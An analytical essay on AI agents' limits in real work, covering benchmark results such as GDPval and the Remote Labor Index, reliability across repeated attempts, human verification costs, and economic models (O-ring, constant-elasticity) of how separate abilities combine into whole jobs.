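Agents do much better when the work consists of documents. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each taking an expert about seven hours on average. According to Epoch AI, another expert then compares the model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with the human's, without being told which is which. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 has a win rate of 70.9% against the professionals. On the Remote Labor Index, the same model did acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The two tests use different standards, but a gap that large suggests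 that the kind of work matters a great deal.

In OpenAI's first round of GDPval, models lost to the experts most often because they hadn't followed the instructions. Some left out required files. GPT-5 lost more often because of formatting than because of missed instructions, and better prompts and software raised its win rate by about five percentage points.

Newer models are hard to tell apart on these tasks. In November 2026, the top six entries in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* were within 36 points of one another, and a 36-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons. The leaderboard ranks models only against one another, so it doesn't show how often a customer would accept their work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are so well defined and self-contained that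 even very high scores wouldn't mean AI could do the whole job.

### Code that works but that nobody would accept

Programmers usually propose changes to shared code as pull requests, which the project's maintainers can merge or send back. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that AI had written for a well-known coding test. They sent some back for failing to do the job or breaking other code, and others for being badly written, a fault the test's automatic grader can't detect.

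Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether a maintainer would merge an AI's work. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. A change scores zero if it fails any of a task's blocking requirements. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the other requirements it meets. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch in October, 45.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2 in November.

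Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, finds that models struggle to infer what users want but don't say, so people have to step in. A user might report a bug in one part of a program and expect the agent to notice the same bug in a similar part. Users also expect it to reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and write tests that would catch a real mistake. Cognition thinks most tests of AI coding are too explicit. One asks for a faster version of a program and specifies how much faster it must be, which features to leave out and how the grader will check it. Real users rarely write instructions like that.

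### Which failures would learning on the job fix?

| Failure | Would learning on the job fix it? |
|---|---|
| Crude drawings and 3D models | Rarely: the agent lacks skill in the trade, not knowledge of the client |
| Missing or corrupt files | No: opening the files before delivery would reveal the fault |
| A house that changes between views | No: all the views are in front of the agent |
| Ignored instructions | No: the client has already written them down |
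| A bug fixed in one place but not another | No: the agent could search the code |
| Ignored conventions | Partly: the code shows many of them, and a maintainer could explain the rest |
| Wrong guesses about what someone wants | Yes, if the same person gives the agent more work |

Most of the failures in these tests belong in the first five rows. A freelancer who had never worked for the client could avoid them, so a lack of experience with the client can't be the main explanation. The freelancer does have years of experience in the trade, but 3D modelling, for example, is much the same for every client, so a developer can train a model to do it before release.

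The tests were unlikely to show much need for learning on the job, because each project stands alone and the Remote Labor Index excludes work that requires dealing with the client directly. The results are good evidence that continual learning isn't what limits AI on one-off projects. But we can infer little from them about an assistant's second month with the same boss, when wrong guesses about what she wants would make up a larger share of the failures.

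### Right almost every time

A model that can do a task may still fail at it occasionally. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs, and the model must count those in the foreground with no steam rising. The questions come in groups of four that differ only in details such as names or layout, and each model answered every question six times.

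If a model got a question right c times out of six, the chance that four attempts picked from those six were all right is:

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four attempts from c. A model that was right five times out of six scores 83% on a single try, but 5 ÷ 15, or 33%, on this measure. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a group gives the chance that all 16 attempts would be right.

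| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and averaged 86% when all 16 attempts had to be right. If their mistakes had been spread evenly over the questions, they would have averaged about 60%. They did better because each model made many of its mistakes on the same few questions. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

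That difference matters for unsupervised work. Suppose an agent counts the boxes in 200 delivery photos a day with 97% accuracy, so it gets six photos wrong. If it only fails when boxes overlap, the firm can send those photos to a person and leave the rest to the agent. If the mistakes could be anywhere, someone has to check all 200 photos. An agent that made only two such mistakes would need fewer corrections, but just as much checking.

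The firm couldn't learn from a short trial which photos to worry about. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicted failure on the others in its group. Each of the 12 best models got three of the four questions right every time in 61% to 85% of the groups where it made any mistakes.

Checking would be easier if a model's output indicated doubt. Kelly and colleagues found expressions of doubt or alternative answers in 39% of the Claude failures they examined, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. But they didn't count how often correct answers were also hedged, so it isn't clear how useful these warnings would be.

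Models fail on these questions more often than they do in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, which is below the best models, and nobody tested whether they would be right 16 times in a row. The results show that even a high average score isn't enough for an employer to stop checking a model's work, but they don't show that people are more consistent than AI.

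Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. Giving Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised its consistency by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only 3 on visual ones. This may be part of why agents do so much worse at design than at documents. An agent that misjudges where things are in a picture can't check its own floor plan. A better memory wouldn't help it much, because remembering earlier pictures doesn't make it easier to count the boxes in a new one.

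### More code, but not as much more software

Even accepted work may not raise what a firm produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied a company that had ordered its 802 developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share that the company later reversed didn't rise.

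The increase was just as large among the 246 developers who were active in both periods, so newly hired enthusiasts can't explain it. Merged pull requests rose 2.31-fold, including engineers who produced nothing in some months, so the extra code didn't simply pile up waiting for approval.

The extra output was fairly cheap. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. That is roughly $45 for each additional pull request, less than an hour of a developer's pay at many firms. The true cost was higher, because the $45 leaves out another AI tool and the time people spent writing and reviewing.

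More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software, though. Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared coding activity with the software that reached users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. At those rates, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

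If writing code had been the only thing holding back releases, code output and releases would have risen together. Testing, approval or deciding what to build may have become the constraint. But each release may also contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases would miss. The weak growth in downloads suggests that users may not have wanted much more software, a limit that better AI memory or coding ability would not ease.

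### Is human checking the constraint?

In the invoice office, the whole firm could process only 10 invoices an hour because one person had to check them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that checking is becoming the limit on the whole economy too. The cost of having an AI do a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience.

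Suppose one lawyer charges $1,000 to draft a contract and another charges $300 to check it. If an AI drafts it for $1, the total falls from $1,300 to $301. After that, a free draft would save only another $1, while halving the cost of checking would save $150.

Catalini and colleagues sort work by these two costs. The table gives an illustrative example of each kind.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
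|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: code with thorough tests | Runaway risk zone: a year of an agent's purchasing decisions |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: a handmade ring | Pure tacit zone: choosing which young scientist to back |

They worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm that skips the checks saves money immediately, while its customers and others may bear much of the harm from hidden mistakes. Competition would then push other firms to skip checks too.

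Programming shows signs of this. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged open-source pull requests people had written with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little stake in a project even got their AI-assisted work approved faster than its core members did. Some of these changes may have been too small to need a review, but people can evidently keep output rising by checking less.

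The results from He and colleagues fit the theory only in part. Merged code more than doubled, so limited review time can't have held the company's output at its old level. The share of reversals stayed steady, which is reassuring, but it wouldn't reflect flaws that nobody had noticed yet.

Catalini and colleagues think that using AI to check AI's work would create false confidence, because the checker would miss some of the same mistakes as the AI that did the work. Two of the tests support them. In one group of questions in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models, from three companies, failed the same version. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human reviewers on older agents. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge would have to open the 3D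 model and inspect it, which takes skills that the agents lack.

An imperfect checker can still be useful. The AI judge ranked the agents in nearly the right order, and agents did better work when a second agent criticised it. A firm could use AI to find most of the mistakes and leave the rest to its staff, although it would still need a way to estimate how many the AI had missed.

Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of people who can check AI's output. Junior staff become experts by doing routine work, so automating that work reduces the supply of future experts. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, thinks AI could do 95% of what he did there as a junior staffer under President Clinton (*AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, 2026). But he learned the trade in that job, and he doesn't think AI could do the chairman's work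 of briefing the president, testifying to Congress and persuading people in meetings.

### Why bigger tasks need more human time

Checking isn't the only thing that takes people's time. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a simple model in which a task consists of E decisions and the human effort, H, is:

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Here ν is the share of decisions that are novel, meaning the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants and has to be told. The other terms are the effort per decision spent checking the output (c_v), correcting mistakes (c_c) and dividing the work into pieces (c_d). If all four stay the same, a task twice as big takes twice as much human effort, however fast the agent is.

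Liang's simulations leave out the work of dividing up the task and count the effort of specifying one decision as one unit. When 30% of decisions are novel, a task of 1,000 decisions takes about 840 units of human effort. A much more accurate agent that also catches most of its own mistakes cuts that to 360. The person then makes almost no corrections, and specifying what they want becomes the largest part of the effort, at 300 units.

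Liang openly builds this result into the model, so the simulations illustrate it but don't test it. "Bottleneck" may also sound too pessimistic, because if the effort per task falls from 840 to 360 units, the same people can complete more than twice as many tasks.

In this model, continual learning could matter most by reducing the number of decisions a person has to specify. The model assumes that the agent learns nothing during the task, which Liang calls the assumption most likely to be wrong. Suppose instead that the tenth decision has a one in ten chance of being novel, the hundredth a one in a hundred chance, and so on. The person would then have to specify only about seven of 1,000 decisions. Checking would still grow with the size of the task unless the person also came to trust the agent enough to check less.

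Continual learning could reduce the time people spend explaining tasks to an agent, but they might still have to check its work. If a photo-counting agent made rare, unpredictable mistakes, for example, someone would need to check every photo.

### Is slow adoption an excuse?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that AI models lack abilities that paid work requires, and he called it "cope" to say that firms simply need more time to adopt AI. He borrowed an argument from Steven Byrnes, who pointed out that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy right away. An AI with the same abilities should fit in even faster, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring would also be less risky, because the firm could copy a worker it already trusted.

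The comparison with skilled immigrants is a good argument against the idea that every new technology must take decades to spread, because firms don't have to reorganise to hire another accountant. But an immigrant accountant has more than ability. They can sign a contract, lose a licence and answer for a mistake in court, and employers have long experience of judging whether to trust a person. Some skilled immigrants, including many doctors, also wait years for permission to practise.

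Patel also cited revenue as evidence, writing that AI companies earned about one ten-thousandth as much as knowledge workers. That would be $5 billion a year, based on the $50 trillion he has used elsewhere for total wages. OpenAI alone took in more than that in 2025, so the gap was already smaller than he suggested.

In programming, it has since narrowed a lot. By April 2026, He and colleagues' company was spending $856 a month per developer on this one AI tool, or about $10,300 a year. If a developer costs $200,000 a year, that is about a twentieth of the developer's cost, up from about one four-hundredth nine months earlier. A company that orders its staff to use AI isn't typical, but the figures show how quickly spending can rise once a tool is useful enough.

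Low revenue can't settle the argument, because either missing abilities or slow adoption would cause it. Patel himself expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without automating all knowledge work.

By contrast, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) compares AI with electricity in *What will be left for us to work on?* and argues that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it, people have to start using them, and organisations have to change how they work. In an abstract for a Stanford seminar (SUpost, 2026), he says the true bottlenecks are in these later stages and expects AI's effects to unfold over decades.

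In an early example from the slides of another of Narayanan's talks, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, it would raise labour productivity by about 0.1% to 0.9%. This low use is consistent with slow adoption, but it might also be because AI couldn't do most of people's work.

Narayanan and Patel draw similar distinctions between tasks and jobs. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes Narayanan as saying that AI will do any task people can specify precisely enough, and that jobs will consist of the work between those tasks, including deciding what to do next. Patel expects better learning to erase this distinction, but Narayanan expects people to keep the work between tasks because they can't foresee everything that might go wrong if they handed it over.

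Patel and Narayanan also define "ability" differently. Narayanan treats reliability as separate from capability and as one of the things that determine whether firms can use AI. Kelly and colleagues cite a study he co-wrote, which found that agents' consistency had improved more slowly than their accuracy. Patel would presumably count unreliability as a missing ability. If a firm won't let an agent pay its bills because the agent occasionally pays one twice, both can cite the case as evidence for their view.

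Missing abilities can themselves slow adoption. An AI that could do an accountant's whole job could take over an existing position, but if it does only 60% of the tasks, the firm has to divide the job differently, decide who checks what, and retrain its staff.

### What would separate the two views

The cleanest test would keep some teams at a large company on one model for two years while others got every new release. If slow adoption is the main limit, the teams with the old model should keep producing more as they learn to use it, and the new releases should add little. If missing abilities are the main limit, the old model's benefits should level off within months and the other teams should pull ahead. He and colleagues found that developers' output kept rising the more they had used AI, which favours Narayanan's view. But the models were improving over the same months, so the two explanations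 are hard to separate.

A start-up has no old procedures to change, so if adoption is the problem, start-ups should get far more from the same models than established competitors do. If they hire nearly as many people as those competitors for the same amount of work, the problem is probably the models.

Freelance work may give the earliest answer, because a client who wants a logo or a floor plan can switch to AI for the next order without reorganising anything. Most don't, understandably, given an acceptance rate of 15.8%. If that rate reached 80% for some kind of work, at a price well below a freelancer's, Patel's view implies that clients would switch within months. If they were still hiring people for most of that work several years later, the cause would probably be something other than the models' abilities.

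## How separate abilities add up to a whole job

How much a missing ability matters to an employer depends on how the work combines it with other abilities. Suppose three things can spoil the finance agent's monthly report: a wrong fact, a broken formula, or a failure to apply something the team has already taught it. In this invented example, the agent gets the facts right in 95% of its reports (recall), the formulas right in 80%, and the team's instructions right in 40% (learning). Depending on how these scores combine, most of its reports could be right or most could be wrong.

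### The average, the product and the minimum

| | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.717 | 0.304 | 0.40 |
| Formulas raised to 0.95 | 0.767 | 0.361 | 0.40 |
| Learning raised to 0.95 instead | 0.90 | 0.722 | 0.80 |

The average gives the agent's overall success rate if each assignment needs only one of the abilities. If a third of the agent's assignments are factual questions, a third are spreadsheets and a third only require it to follow old instructions, it gets 71.7% of them right.

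Multiplying the three success rates is right if every report needs all three abilities and the faults occur independently. Of 1,000 reports, 950 have the right facts, 760 of those also have working formulas, and 304 of those also follow the team's instructions.

The minimum is right if the faults cluster in the same reports. If every report with a wrong fact or a broken formula also misses an instruction, the 40% that follow the instructions have no faults. The usable share is lower than the product if no report has more than one fault. In that case, 5% have a wrong fact, 20% have a broken formula and 60% miss an instruction, which leaves 15% usable.

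The best ability to improve depends on which rule applies. Under the average, adding 0.15 to any score adds 0.05 to the total, so learning is the best target only because it has the most room to rise. Under the minimum, better formulas add nothing to the total until learning passes 0.80, after which formulas become the limit.

When the ability scores are multiplied together, output is x × R, where x is one ability's score and R is the product of the others. Any increase in x raises output, and raising it to a perfect 1 multiplies output by 1/x. For this agent, perfect recall would multiply output by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, perfect formulas by 1.25, and perfect learning by 2.5. All three abilities limit output to some degree, so it is more useful to ask which limits it most.

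The same arithmetic gives rough estimates for the simulated banking tasks, where having the right policies in the prompt raised the best models' success rate from about 25% to about 40%. If the product rule holds, retrieval scores about 0.63 (0.25 ÷ 0.40) and everything else combined scores about 0.40. Perfect retrieval would multiply the success rate by 1.6, while perfecting everything else would multiply it by 2.5. This assumes the two kinds of failure are independent, which they may not be.

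### The constant-elasticity formula

Economists have a formula that covers the whole range from the average to the minimum:

Y = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + … + wₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Each x is a score, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. If the price of one input rises by 1% relative to another, a cost-minimising firm will use about σ% less of it relative to the other.

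When σ is extremely large, ρ is close to 1 and the formula gives the average. It gives the minimum as σ approaches 0 and the geometric mean as σ approaches 1. For three equally weighted abilities, the geometric mean is the cube root of their product. Taking the root turns 0.304 into 0.672, but it doesn't change which improvement helps most.

At σ = 0.3, a value that some growth economists use, the finance agent's overall score is 0.567. Raising its formulas score to 0.95 increases the overall score by 2%, to 0.579, while raising its learning score to 0.95 increases it by 57%, to 0.890. Improving one weak ability can therefore provide nearly all of the possible gain, even when the overall score isn't simply the lowest ability score.

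### What the AGI score averages away

The best-known attempt to combine AI's abilities into one score averages them. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 for reasoning, 4 for visual processing, and 0 for storing long-term memories, which the paper treats as continual learning.

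In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system could earn 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a total of 90 and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited it, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. They also compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which supports a total closer to the lowest score than to the average they chose.

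In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) recalculated the scores with the constant-elasticity formula, averaging the results over values of ρ from 1, which gives the simple average, down to −1, which makes weak abilities lower the score sharply. GPT-5 fell from a simple average of 58, by Fourati's figures, to 24, and GPT-4 fell from 27 to 7.

Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because one of its scores is zero. Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces that zero with a millionth of full marks, a value unrelated to how well GPT-5 remembers things. A value a thousand times smaller would have given 8%, and a value of 1% would have given 39%.

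Fourati also imagined a successor whose only improvement was scoring 30% on memory instead of zero. Its simple average would rise by just 3 points, but by my calculation, its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

Fourati argues that 24 is more realistic than 58 because GPT-5 scored only 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This is weak support, since percentages on two different tests need not match.

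Neither the product nor the minimum of these ten scores is a good measure of usefulness at work. Either one would make GPT-5 worthless, yet people paid for it. Much of what they wanted evidently didn't require long-term memory, or something else supplied it. *A Definition of AGI* describes the use of long context windows in place of memory and search tools in place of recall. It calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and warns that they are expensive and break down over weeks of work. It also says the score isn't meant to predict automation.

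A score near the top of the scale does require some points on every ability. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report Khoja's forecast of a 50% chance that a released model will score above 95 by the end of 2028. Such a model would need more than half the points for memory storage, because full marks on the other nine abilities add up to only 90. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps, but they think continual learning needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models.

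### Kremer's O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer applied the product rule to work in 1993. His O-ring model is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although thousands of other parts worked. In the model, a product has full value only if every task succeeds, and a worker's skill is the probability of completing a task successfully.

Small differences in skill at each step have large effects on the whole job. In a job with ten steps, a worker who gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 60% of jobs without a mistake. At 99% per step, the worker finishes 90% without a mistake, an increase of half.

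Kremer also assumes that several less skilled workers can't replace one highly skilled worker. This matters for AI because it is easy to run many copies of a model. A thousand mediocre edits of a podcast can't replace a good one. But extra attempts can make up for lower skill when a good result is easy to recognise. Three independent attempts, each with a 40% chance of success, will produce at least one success 78% of the time. The Navier–Stokes agents benefited from this because Lean could reject their bad proofs. Extra attempts don't help when every copy lacks the same information. If nobody has told them about refunds, for example, they will probably all report the wrong revenue.

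### When machines take over some of the tasks

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, added machines to Kremer's model. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the set-up. A worker divides h hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. Output is the product of the qualities:

before automation: (ah/n)ⁿ

after machines take over k tasks at quality θ: θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

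The worker now has more time for each remaining task, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus effect. Suppose an analyst spends eight hours on four tasks, and a machine takes over one of them at the same quality. The analyst can spend a third more time on each of the other three, so output rises by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4. Output would still rise if the machine's work were worse than the analyst's, as long as it were more than about 42% as good.

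That result depends heavily on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. If the analyst already gets each of the other three tasks right 95% of the time, extra hours can raise output by at most about 17%. The focus effect should be larger for a lawyer who is too rushed to think about strategy than for a clerk whose entries are already accurate.

The model also implies that firms may adopt AI in bursts, because automating one task changes the return on automating the next. Imas adds that a firm has the strongest reason to automate the last task left to a person, because it saves the whole salary only when no tasks remain. A long-haul driver's job is mostly driving, so one reliable system could replace the driver. A consultant analyses data, makes slides, deals with clients and coordinates a team, so automating the slides would still leave the other three tasks.

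In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses Dario Amodei's remark that if AI does 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent". If AI takes over document review, a lawyer might serve more clients, or the firm might need fewer lawyers. The outcome depends partly on whether lower prices and better service attract enough new work to keep the same number of lawyers busy.

### Weak links in the whole economy

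Economists who study growth apply similar reasoning to everything an economy produces. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which people and machines can replace each other within a task, but different tasks are poor substitutes for one another. The paper sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3. More computing therefore can't make up for a shortage of people to do the tasks that computers can't, which the paper calls weak links.

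The formula gives a ceiling on what partial automation can achieve. If machines do a share s of equally important tasks in unlimited amounts, and people concentrate on the rest, output can rise by a factor of at most:

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks machines do | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | about 720 | about 134,000 |

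A weak link can therefore limit output while still allowing a very large increase. At 90% automation, output can rise to at most 10 times its original level under the strictest rule, and 27 times at σ = 0.3. Actual gains would be smaller, because machines never produce unlimited amounts.

Jones and Tonetti base their case for a low σ partly on computers' share of income. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of income in American business fell from around 4.3% in the dot-com era to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other things, firms would probably have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. Jones and Tonetti also rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Both kinds of evidence concern whole economies, so they are weak evidence of how memory and spreadsheet skills combine inside one AI agent.

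History suggests that automating new tasks matters more than improving machines on old ones. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their subsequent growth in total factor productivity, the output they get from a given amount of labour and capital. The figure is uncertain, partly because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks had been automated.

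Their forecasts vary widely. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until the model's output becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects the largest gains to come only when machines do the vast majority of these tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes weak links.

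### Restrepo's bottleneck work

Pascual Restrepo distinguishes work that an economy needs to keep growing from work that it doesn't. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives the formal definition, under which a task is a bottleneck if, whenever output grows without limit, either the amount of that task or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit.

If tasks combine as an average, none is a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition, because output can grow forever through the other tasks while an extra unit of the neglected one stays worth the same. If they combine as a minimum, every task is a bottleneck, because output can't grow without more of each. If they combine as a product, every task is also a bottleneck, because an extra unit of the scarce task becomes more and more valuable as the others keep growing. Restrepo's definition is about long-run growth,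 so a bottleneck task needn't be what limits a firm today.

In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all of the bottleneck work. People may keep some other work, but their share of total income shrinks towards zero as computing power grows. Bara changes one assumption, making physical tasks much more expensive to automate than mental ones. In an illustrative example, AI takes over the mental work after about 12 years and the physical work after about 92. In between, workers keep about half of all income. The dates depend on very rough guesses about computing costs, but the example shows how human work can stay valuable for decades if one kind of task is much harder to automate than the rest.

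### A case where the minimum decides

AI research may be limited by the weaker of two kinds of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a set of complementary tasks, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of the tasks, while greater efficiency lets the same computers do more work on the tasks AI can already do. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing is spread over more and more tasks, and if only efficiency improves, progress is still limited by how fast people can do the rest.

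Each kind of progress has a return, which measures how many times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, the pace depends on the smaller return:

r* = min(efficiency return, capability return)

If r* is above 1, AI progress keeps accelerating even with no additional computers or researchers. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so raising the capability return would not change r*. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. The estimates are very uncertain, and progress kept accelerating in only 49% of the simulations. The model also leaves out the computing needed to train models and run experiments, which could limit progress more than either efficiency or capability.

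### Uneven ability

Two agents with the same average score can differ in how often they get a whole job right. An agent that scores 0.717 on each of recall, formulas and learning has the same average as the finance agent, whose scores are uneven. If every report needs all three abilities, the even agent gets 36.8% of reports right, while the finance agent gets 30.4%.

But the uneven agent is better if a person can take over its weak part. Suppose someone on the team makes sure every report follows the firm's instructions. The uneven agent then gets 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, of reports right, while the even agent gets 51%. So unevenness can help a firm that knows where its agent is weak.

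A single score can also hide uneven performance within an ability. GPT-5 scored 70% for reasoning in the AGI test, but Fourati notes that it got full marks for deduction and planning and zero for adapting to rules it had to infer from feedback. An employer who needed that last skill would learn little from the 70%. Similarly, Gans notes that two occupations may have the same average exposure to AI, with the exposure concentrated in a few tasks in one and spread across all tasks in the other.

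A problem with the product rule is that its result depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. If formulas score 0.80 as one ability, splitting them into two skills that each score 0.80 lowers their contribution to 0.64, although the agent hasn't changed. The product makes sense only if each score measures a separate chance of failure.

### When a weak ability matters less

The product rule is too pessimistic if only some of the work needs the weak ability. Suppose 30% of the finance agent's reports depend on past instructions. The agent gets 30.4% of those reports right and 76% of the others, or about 62% overall. Perfect learning would raise the overall rate to 76%, multiplying output by 1.22 instead of 2.5. If the firm could sort its work so that each assignment needed only one ability, the overall rate would be an average of the agent's success rates on each ability, weighted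 by how much of the work needed it.

The rule also assumes that a faulty report is worthless. Kremer mentions that clothes with slight imperfections sell for half price. If faulty reports also kept half their value, the original agent's reports would average 65% of full value, and raising learning to 0.95 would increase that to 86%. That is a gain of about a third, whereas the share of perfect reports would more than double.

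Workarounds can raise an ability's effective score without improving the model. If a file of standing instructions lifted learning from 0.40 to 0.70, the share of good reports would rise from 30% to 53%. The firm could also redesign the task so that the team fills in a short form each month stating how to treat refunds and late invoices. The agent would no longer need to remember those rules, but the team would have to spend time on the form.

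Firms can redraw whole jobs in the same way. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps, some of which AI can do in an unbroken chain. The firm then groups the remaining steps into jobs, weighing the benefits of specialisation against the cost of coordinating more people. Gans suggests, for example, that if AI reads a hospital's scans, the radiologist might both consult with doctors and supervise the AI, or the hospital might have a specialist supervise it.

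*Workflows and Automation* argues that people may do one task partly because it makes them better at another. An accountant who enters the invoices may notice unusual payments that a colleague reading only the totals would miss. Automating the first few of these related tasks may add little, because the accountant still has to do some of the automated ones to stay good at the rest. The gains come when machines can do enough of the tasks for the accountant to stop doing them.

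It can also be hard to list everything a job requires. Narayanan, quoted in Willison (2025), observed that radiology employment was growing even though, as far as he could tell, nobody had identified a task that radiologists do better than AI. He suspects that most people couldn't list the tasks in their own job completely enough that automating them all would automate the job. An omitted ability matters most under the product rule. Raising the finance agent's learning to 0.95 should make 72% of its reports right. But if the job also requires noticing when an instruction no longer makes sense, and the agent does that only half the time, only 36% of its reports will be right.

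## Whether another bottleneck will follow

If the finance agent learned to follow every instruction, broken formulas would become the main fault in its reports. When a job needs several abilities, improving the weakest one leaves the next weakest as the limit. Patel also expects a new limit after continual learning, but he argues from the history of AI. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he recalls three abilities that people thought would be enough to automate most office work: general understanding, few-shot learning (picking up a task from a few examples) and reasoning. Models acquired all three, but most office work still needs people.

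Patel made the same mistake. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. He therefore expects continual learning to fall short too. He forecasts that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on it and models will have begun to earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but they won't have automated all knowledge work. He expects to be saying then that models need further abilities, which he calls X, Y and Z, before they can earn trillions.

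Patel doesn't say what X, Y and Z are, so almost any remaining weakness would fit the December 2025 forecast. But the forecast would still be wrong if AI automated all knowledge work by 2030.

### Moving the goalposts

Optimists about AI often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by demanding something harder each time a model does what they asked for. Patel thinks this criticism is often fair, but that it is sometimes reasonable to ask for more. Someone who expected reasoning to automate office work and saw that it didn't has learned that office work takes more than reasoning.

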